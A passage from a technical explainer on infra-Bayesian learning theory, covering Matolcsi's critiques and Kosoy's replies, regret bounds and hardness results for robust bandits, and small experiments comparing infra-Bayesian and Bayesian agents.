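| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 900 | $6.40 | 32% |
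| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 44,100 | $6.27 | 19% |

Matolcsi thinks the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class of sets might be small enough for the agent to handle, yet rich enough to include a close approximation to any environment the agent is likely to meet. He calls the direction promising but doesn't know how to state this condition precisely.

Even with a good hypothesis, the guarantee covers only the agent's total reward. If an agent that guesses bits has learned that every fourth bit is 0, it is guaranteed to get at least a quarter of its guesses right, because an adversary who knows its policy could make all the others wrong. On the square-free sequence, the agent could meet this guarantee by guessing 1 every time, which would be right about 61% of the time but wrong on every fourth bit. If the agent could flip a coin that the adversary couldn't foresee, the guarantee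 would rise to 62.5%, which rules this policy out. But a policy that got every fourth bit wrong and all the others right would still meet the higher guarantee. Success on some bits can offset errors on others, as it did for FAULTY in the Bayesian mixture. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster does not have this weakness, because its forecasts for the fourth bits have to converge to the right answer.

Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this result. Kosoy replied that what matters is how well the agent achieves its goals overall, and that a wrong guess on a fourth bit might make other bits easier to guess. This is a good reason not to demand correct guesses in every environment. But the guarantee also permits errors on fourth bits when the guesses have no effect on the sequence, and those errors are a pure loss.

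The Morse-code failure is still possible with an equally contrived prior over sets. When the message appears, a hypothesis that leaves the observations open gives the agent no reason to avoid Y. The worst case under that hypothesis is an unbroken run of 1s, in which no message appears, so the agent's planned response to a message doesn't affect the plan's worst-case value. The hypothesis that the promise is true favors Y, so the agent plays Y. Matolcsi thinks that a simplicity prior over sets might prevent this, but that one over ordinary environments might too.

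### The hot stove

Infra-Bayesianism is supposed to let an agent learn that a hot stove burns without modeling the rest of the world. Matolcsi argues that unexplained good luck can undo this. In his story, an agent that expects the worst of everything it can't model has learned not to touch the stove. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains why an adversary would allow this, so it has no plan for the situation and celebrates by touching the stove.

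Suppose a burn costs $1 and a day's other costs range from $0 to $10. The agent's only hypothesis is that the stove always burns and that the other costs can be anything in this range. It touches the stove whenever the other costs have so far averaged less than $8 per day. To make it keep touching the stove, an adversary would have to hold those costs to about $8 per day, for a total of about $9. The adversary does more harm by charging $10 every day, and then the agent never touches the stove. No policy can do better in that worst case, so this one has no regret in the long run. But if the other costs average $4, the agent burns its hand every day.

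Kosoy objected that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, which it must do to learn. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already been burned many times, and that it was strange for the guarantee against touching the stove to disappear in good weather. Kosoy agreed that low regret doesn't rule out touching it, but thought natural algorithms would behave better. From time to time, such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It would touch the stove only if doing so were part of the best policy for some plausible hypothesis.

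She then considered a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little random noise is added to the true hypothesis. With noise, good luck sometimes happens even in the worst case, so an agent that touches the stove after good luck does worse. She withdrew this proposal in the same comment, because a set and a larger set containing it can both be true, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never finish learning that the stove always burns, because touching it might have some benefit that the agent hasn't tested.

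This is a reasonable defence of occasional experiments, but the policy in the example burns its hand every day and learns nothing from it. The guarantee permits that policy, so we have to rely on the design of the algorithm to exclude it.

A natural repair is to add hypotheses that limit the average of the other costs. A limit of $4, for example, would leave the agent no room for daily burns. But it is hard to choose the period for the average. A limit that applies to every 100 days is a proper credal hypothesis, but a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad days, like the coin with doubling runs, eventually violates it. A limit on the long-run average rules out nothing in any finite period, which was also the problem with the earlier limit on the long-run share of heads.

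The remaining option is to limit the average over the agent's lifetime, but the hypothesis would then depend on γ. Learnability requires each hypothesis to stay the same as γ approaches 1. Matolcsi illustrates why with the hypothesis that the stove will burn the agent for half its lifetime and then start turning things to gold. The agent could test this only by touching the stove for half its life. If the hypothesis instead specified 10,000 burns, a sufficiently patient agent could test it in a small fraction of its lifetime.

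### How much the guarantees are worth

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than those of the classical theory. He doubted that anyone would find a class of sets detailed enough to give good guarantees and still small enough for a realistic agent.

Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a rich but tractable prior exists. She notes that a version of the Solomonoff prior with limits on computation would almost work, and that the only obstacle is a complicated fact about computational difficulty. She also cites deep learning as evidence that simple algorithms can succeed in many domains. One way to build such a prior, she suggests, is to start from an intractable simplicity prior and replace each hypothesis with a larger set that contains it and is easier to handle. If the truth was among the original hypotheses, it lies in one of the sets, but that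 set may be too large to guarantee much.

Matolcsi also complained that the theory had produced few results that would interest outsiders. He distinguished internal results, which concern the theory's own concepts, from external ones, which answer questions people were already asking. He counted the treatment of Newcomb's problem as external and the theorems about robust bandits as internal. Kosoy replied that the distinction is blurry because, if sets of distributions belong in the right theory of intelligent agents, theorems about them help answer the original question. She also argued that a strong enough regret bound would be evidence that an algorithm is close to general intelligence.

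Matolcsi wrote before the two 2025 papers on regret bounds. Those papers make the guarantees more precise, but they still compare the agent with a worst-case value, so they don't remove the weakness in the stove example.

### Preferences without negative values

Matolcsi's other objection concerns the monotonicity principle, which requires an agent to act as if no event had negative value. The principle comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory with the view that something exists if a particular computation is running anywhere in the universe. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi argues that infra-Bayesianism in general leads to the same principle, assuming that exact copies of a bad experience add less and less to the total harm.

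Suppose that n exact copies of a person enduring a century of torture have a value of −1,000,000 × √n, and that a child's ice cream has a value of 1. The agent can give the child an ice cream by creating one such person. If its hypothesis allows up to a trillion copies in places it has never observed, the worst case contains all of them, and one more lowers the value by only about 0.5. The worst case contains no hidden ice creams, so the new one adds its full value of 1, and the agent accepts the deal.

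If the harm grew in proportion to the number of copies, the new person would lower the value by 1,000,000 and the agent would refuse. But Matolcsi thinks many people share his view of copies and a good decision theory should accommodate it. He adds that an ordinary Bayesian has no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be running somewhere. For example, suppose the agent also has a hypothesis that allows at most 100 hidden copies. Under that hypothesis, one more copy lowers the value by about 50,000, so the agent refuses the deal if it gives the hypothesis a weight of more than about 1 in 100,000. The problem is therefore serious only for agents whose hypotheses all allow vast numbers of copies.

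Kosoy built that assumption into physicalism because it makes hypotheses behave well mathematically when the agent refines its description of the world. She conjectures that this matters for learning but doesn't know whether the assumption is necessary. At times she has considered accepting the principle, on the grounds that an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness instead. Matolcsi strongly opposes this. Kosoy has called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to physicalism, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) returns to the problem.

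A reader of Matolcsi's post proposed a different remedy, called "Meso-Bayesianism". The reader thought pessimism was usually sensible, because random changes to a city or a human body nearly always make things worse. But such changes can improve a situation that is already worse than random, as when meteorites fall on a minefield and clear some of the mines. The proposal gives a completely randomised world a value of zero and assumes the adversary pushes everything towards that value instead of the worst possible outcome. The reader offered no theorems. An agent that reasoned this way could get less reward than it expected against a truly hostile opponent, so it would lose the lower bound on reward that was Kosoy's reason for assuming the worst.

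## Bandits whose outcomes are only partly specified

Learnability alone doesn't determine how long an agent takes to learn or how much computation it needs. Kosoy and her co-authors have answered both questions for some robust bandits.

Kosoy and Pathak define the game as follows. Both sides know the number of rounds, T. Before the first round, the adversary picks a true credal hypothesis h* from a class that the learner knows. This hypothesis gives each action x a credal set h*(x) of outcome distributions. Every round then has four steps:

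1. The learner picks an action x.
2. The adversary sees x and picks a distribution from h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a function it knows.

The learner never finds out which hypothesis the adversary picked. Regret is again T·V minus the learner's expected total reward, where V is the highest worst-case value of any single action under h*.

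### One known action and one uncertain one

Suppose the learner knows that action A pays $0.50 on average. Action B pays $1 or nothing. Under the true hypothesis, the chance that B pays is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the adversary can choose a new value in every round. A's worst-case value is $0.50 and B's is $0.30, so V is $0.50 and the benchmark over 10,000 rounds is $5,000. A learner that always plays A has no regret. One that always plays B has a regret of $2,000 if the chance is always 0.3, and −$3,000 if it is always 0.8.

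The learner doesn't know B's interval. If the interval ran from 0.6 to 0.8, V would be $0.60 and the learner should play B. One rule works for every interval. The learner plays B until it has earned $200 less than A would have paid on average, then plays A from then on. If the interval starts below 0.5, the benchmark is A's $5,000, and the rule's regret is at most about $200. If the interval starts at 0.5 or above, the learner should stay with B. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that bad luck makes it switch is then at most 0.034%, which adds less than $2 to its regret.

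For a million rounds, an allowance of $2,000 gives the same small chance of a mistaken switch. A game a hundred times longer therefore has only ten times the regret, so regret grows like √T. No learner can improve on this rate in general, because it is the best possible for ordinary bandits.

### Competing with hindsight

The traditional agnostic guarantee for non-realizable problems compares the learner with the best fixed action, or the best policy in some class, chosen in hindsight. The rule above does badly by this standard. Suppose the chance that B pays is 0.3 for the first 4,000 rounds and 0.8 for the other 6,000. The learner gives up on B after about 1,000 rounds and earns about $4,800, for a regret of $200. Always playing B would have earned $6,000, about $1,200 more. In the same game stretched to a million rounds, the learner's regret is about $2,000, but its shortfall against always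 playing B is about $102,000.

The best action in hindsight is a harder benchmark than the best worst-case value, V. Whatever the adversary does, the action that guarantees V has an expected reward of at least V in every round, so the best action in hindsight would have an expected total reward of at least T·V over T rounds. A learner with low regret against the best action in hindsight therefore also has low regret in the robust game.

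When there are only a few actions, credal sets aren't needed to obtain a regret bound. Exp3, a standard algorithm that favours actions with high past rewards but keeps trying the others, uses no hypotheses and falls short of the best of k actions by about √(kT) over T rounds.

The agnostic approach gives weaker guarantees when there are many actions or policies. Kosoy and Pathak note that the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, so a million policies multiply it by a thousand. For infinite classes, a guarantee is often impossible. Researchers can avoid this by assuming that similar actions would have earned similar rewards in the same round, but an adversary that reacts to the chosen action can violate that assumption. A robust bandit requires only that the *set* of possible outcomes vary regularly with the action. However, its guarantee uses an easier benchmark and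 assumes that one of the learner's credal hypotheses is true.

Another approach keeps the hindsight benchmark but weakens the adversary. A smoothed adversary cannot put too much probability on any small group of outcomes, and this restriction defines a credal set. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner knows this set in advance, whereas in a robust bandit it must learn which set applies.

### An optimistic learner

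Kosoy's 2024 thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, contains the first regret bounds for this game with infinitely many actions. One of its examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is fixed, but the split between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films on show and the light settings. A credal hypothesis therefore specifies the average number of leisure trips and of trips on the third road, but not the split.

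Suppose these averages are 600 and 200 trips a day, and each light has a two-minute cycle. A light that is red for s seconds delays the average driver by s²/240 seconds. If every light is red for half the cycle, drivers wait a total of 15,000 seconds a day. The city can guarantee a total of 14,400 by giving each leisure road 48 seconds of red. Cutting the beach road's red light to 30 seconds would then lower the total to 13,320 if everyone went to the beach, but raise it to 16,830 if everyone went to the cinema. A city that can't predict the split should therefore give the two roads equal red time.

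Kosoy's theorem covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal 600". It doesn't cover the interval for B in the earlier game. Kosoy warns that hypotheses that only bound the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. This problem didn't arise in the earlier game because it had only two actions.

The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence so far. It optimistically picks the hypothesis with the highest value under the worst the adversary could do within it, and repeatedly plays the best action under that hypothesis. If the average outcome agrees with the hypothesis, the learner's average reward is about as high as that value, or higher. The value is at least V if the true hypothesis is still in the set, so the learner has little regret. If the average outcome conflicts with the hypothesis, the algorithm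 waits until it has enough data to narrow the set substantially, then discards the hypotheses that don't fit and chooses again.

Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with T, the regret is at most of order

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √T.

D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown parameters, and D_W is the number of independent equations. R measures the size of the largest parameter vector after rescaling the hypotheses as favourably as possible. S measures how steeply the solutions of the equations cut through the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The number of actions doesn't appear because the algorithm only plays actions that are best under some hypothesis.

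Regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to log T, if the learner can easily rule out false hypotheses. This requires that whenever a false hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one, and the best action under it is in fact inferior, the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that action are separated by a gap of at least some fixed size. The learner can then reject the false hypothesis after a limited number of rounds. The game with A and B has no such gap, because the intervals from 0.3 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.8 overlap.

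Kosoy hoped to extend the theory to reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change a state that persists between rounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) does this for tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the paper's general framework also includes robust linear bandits. The paper doesn't address computational efficiency, which Kosoy's thesis also left as an open question.

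### Learning the constraints with an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case in which the learner needs only a reasonable amount of computation. Each action x is a point in a ball, and so is each outcome y. The balls can have any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear in x and y. A hypothesis is a set of equations,

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

that the mean outcome has to satisfy. The adversary may choose any distribution over the outcome ball with such a mean.

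In a small example, the action x is a number from −1 to 1, the outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is y₂. The true hypothesis is that the mean of y₁ equals 0.6x. If the learner plays x = 0, the adversary can choose the point (0, −1), for a reward of −1. If the learner plays x = 1, the mean of y₁ must be 0.6, and since the outcome lies in the disc, the mean of y₂ is then at least −0.8, which is the best worst-case value.

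The theory requires the constraints to stay away from tangency, where they only touch the edge of the ball. If the constraint were y₁ = 1, the only permitted outcome would be (1, 0), with a reward of 0. But if the learner had misjudged the constraint and the true one were y₁ = 0.99, the reward could be as low as −0.14. The same error of 0.01 near y₁ = 0.6 changes the worst case by less than 0.01. Kosoy and Pathak therefore fix a number S between 0 and 1 and require that any point that satisfies the equations but lies a distance δ outside the ball be within δ/S of some permitted outcome. In the example, S can be as high as 0.8, while for the constraint y₁ = 0.99 it would be at most 0.14.

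To learn the equations, the learner combines each action and its mean outcome into a vector (1, x, y). The vectors that satisfy the equations form a subspace. If the learner could see mean outcomes without noise, each new vector would either lie in the space spanned by the earlier ones or add a dimension to it. In the example, the vectors have four coordinates and satisfy one equation, so the subspace has three dimensions and at most three vectors could add a dimension.

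When observations are noisy, the learner can't establish a new dimension from a single one, so it instead keeps an ellipsoid of vectors it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts as a small ball, then stretches in the directions the learner observes and stays thin in the others.

The learner doesn't need to learn directions that the adversary never uses. Suppose the adversary keeps the mean of y₂ at 0.3 in every round. The learner comes to treat this as another constraint and overestimates the worst-case value of each action, which is −0.8 or lower. This mistake does no harm, because the learner keeps earning 0.3. If the adversary later lowers y₂ to −0.8, the new average falls outside the ellipsoid, and the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. The adversary can exploit the learner's ignorance only by revealing something new, and it soon has nothing new to reveal.

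In the warm-up version of the algorithm, the learner repeats one action throughout each block of n rounds. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some action, the learner plays that action. Otherwise, it plays the action with the best worst case over the outcomes in the ellipsoid. After the block, it enlarges the ellipsoid if the block's average outcome lies outside it.

If the average lies inside, the learner has earned about what it expected. Its regret for the block is then at most of order √n, because the average of n outcomes has an error of about 1/√n. If the average lies outside, the block may cost as much as n, but each such block increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. The total regret is therefore of order

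n log n + T/√n,

which is smallest, apart from logarithms, when n is about T^(2/3). The regret then also grows like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the blocks have 10,000 rounds and each term is about 10,000, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

The warm-up version wastes time by finishing every block, even when the first few outcomes are unlike anything the learner has seen. The improved version can end a block early. It gives each outcome a penalty p, the squared distance from the origin measured relative to the ellipsoid, so outcomes in unfamiliar directions have large penalties. After each round, the learner calculates p for the average outcome of the block's n rounds so far, and ends the block once n × p reaches 1. The block ends after two rounds if the average has a penalty of 0.5, and after a thousand if the penalty is 0.001.

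The learner also chooses actions differently, valuing each at the lowest sum of the reward and λ times the penalty over all outcomes in the ball. Outcomes outside the ellipsoid now count as unlikely instead of impossible. Each block adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ. There are only about log T blocks, so the total regret is of order λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T gives a regret of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, the figure falls from 10,000 to 1,000. According to the paper's disclosure, this improvement came from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had the authors' notes. Kosoy and Pathak had proved most of the T^(2/3) bound themselves.

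Choosing an action is the main computational difficulty, because the learner has to find the action whose minimum value over outcomes is largest. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation problem with a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. In 2016 Daniel Bienstock showed how to solve such problems approximately in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

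The bound grows as √T, but its constants are large. For a game the size of the small example, with S = 0.8, the explicit bound exceeds the full range of the reward, 2 per round, until about 240 billion rounds. Until then, even a learner choosing at random would satisfy it. Worst-case bounds are often very loose, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

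### Small changes that make learning hard

Slightly different versions of this game are NP-hard, which means that an efficient learner for them would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Kosoy and Pathak's results are as follows:

| Actions | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient learner with low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear equations | Yes |
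| Simplex | Ball | Linear equations | Yes, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Linear equations | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear equations | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Outcome's coefficients depend on the action | NP-hard |

A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a similar shape in more dimensions. The version with a simplex of outcomes matters most, because the possible ways to assign probabilities to a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In another of Kosoy's examples from 2024, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines and sees which of three symptoms occur, so there are eight possible outcomes. The efficient algorithm doesn't apply to problems of this kind, and no algorithm is likely to handle all of them efficiently as the number of outcomes grows.

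When the actions form a cube, finding the best one can be computationally hard. Take a network of points, some of them joined in pairs. An action gives each point a number between −1 and 1, and the hypothesis ties part of the outcome to the differences between joined points. Since the outcome has to stay within the ball, large differences leave the adversary less room to lower the reward. The best action therefore gives each point either −1 or 1 so that as many joined pairs as possible get opposite values. Finding such an assignment is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

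In this version, finding the best action is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Learning is at least as hard, because we could use an efficient learner to solve the same problem. We would simulate the game with an adversary that always chooses the worst permitted outcome, then pick one of the learner's actions at random. If the learner's average regret is small, that action is probably close to the best.

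Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Suppose the hypothesis specifies a hidden group of k people, and the learner has to choose k people each round. It then sees which pairs of people are friends, and its reward is the share of pairs in its chosen group who are friends. The hypothesis guarantees that all members of the hidden group are friends with each other, but leaves all other pairs open. A learner that knew the hidden group would choose it. A learner that doesn't know it has to find some group of k mutual friends to achieve low regret. This is the clique problem, which is also NP-hard. The adversary can show the same network every round, in which case the learner has all the information it needs after the first round and lacks only the computing power.

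These results show that using sets of distributions isn't enough to remove the computational obstacle that motivated Kosoy's theory. A credal hypothesis can leave out the complicated parts of the world, but a learner may still be unable to find the best action under it. The efficient algorithm depends on the balls being smooth as well as on the hypotheses being incomplete.

### Experiments with small agents

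*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes what it calls the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind. The agent stores its belief as a finite list of a-measures. As a check, the researchers gave it a single a-measure and ran it on four ordinary two-action bandits. Its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's, as the theory predicts.

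The next test used two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first action and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and either probability can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second action, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it gets 0.3 less per round than the better action would give. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first action is better could get 0.5 less.

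But this comparison depends on the Bayesian agents' prior. The researchers made these agents completely certain of one corner of the permitted range, and acknowledge that a uniform prior over the range would also favour the second action. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here either. It would keep playing the second action even if the first had yielded more reward for thousands of rounds, because its only hypothesis allows the chances to change at any time. A learner that also had hypotheses with narrower intervals could exploit such a pattern.

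The researchers also tested Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10 instead of $1,000 and $1 million. Taking one box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched at that point. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this tests the decision rule but not learning.

The most informative experiment has a trap. One action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world there is nothing more to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying action occasionally costs 1,000. The reported figures imply that each run lasted 100 steps and that this catastrophe had a 1% chance each time the agent played the trapped action. The infra-Bayesian agent had no probability for the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent had a definite one. The greedy Bayesian always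 plays the action with the highest expected reward:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

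In Thompson sampling, a Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it. This barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, which still had a median regret of 595.2.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up more than half of its possible reward. It typically earned about 30 over 100 steps, while the better action would have earned about 70. It never tried that action often enough to learn that it was safe. The Bayesian agent did better on average, even counting the catastrophes. Only 1% of worlds were risky, and its expected loss in each was at most 960, so the risky worlds added no more than 9.6 to its average regret.

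These figures measure regret against an agent that knows the true world, which is a stricter standard than the one for robust bandits. If we treat "safe or risky" as a single credal hypothesis, its best worst-case value is 0.3 per step, and the infra-Bayesian agent earns about that much in safe worlds. By Kosoy's definition, the agent has almost no regret, even though it gives up 40 of a possible 70.

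The large advantage in risky worlds also depends on an extreme error by the Bayesian agent, which expected 1% of worlds to be risky when 99% were. With a 1% chance of losing 1,000, the trapped action is worth 0.7 − 10q to an agent that assigns the risky world probability q. The other action is worth 0.3, so any Bayesian agent with q above 4% would avoid the trap once it knew which action gave the higher reward. The title's claim therefore holds in these tests only against Bayesian agents with badly chosen priors. The paper notes that its agent handles only small problems without persistent states, and that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.
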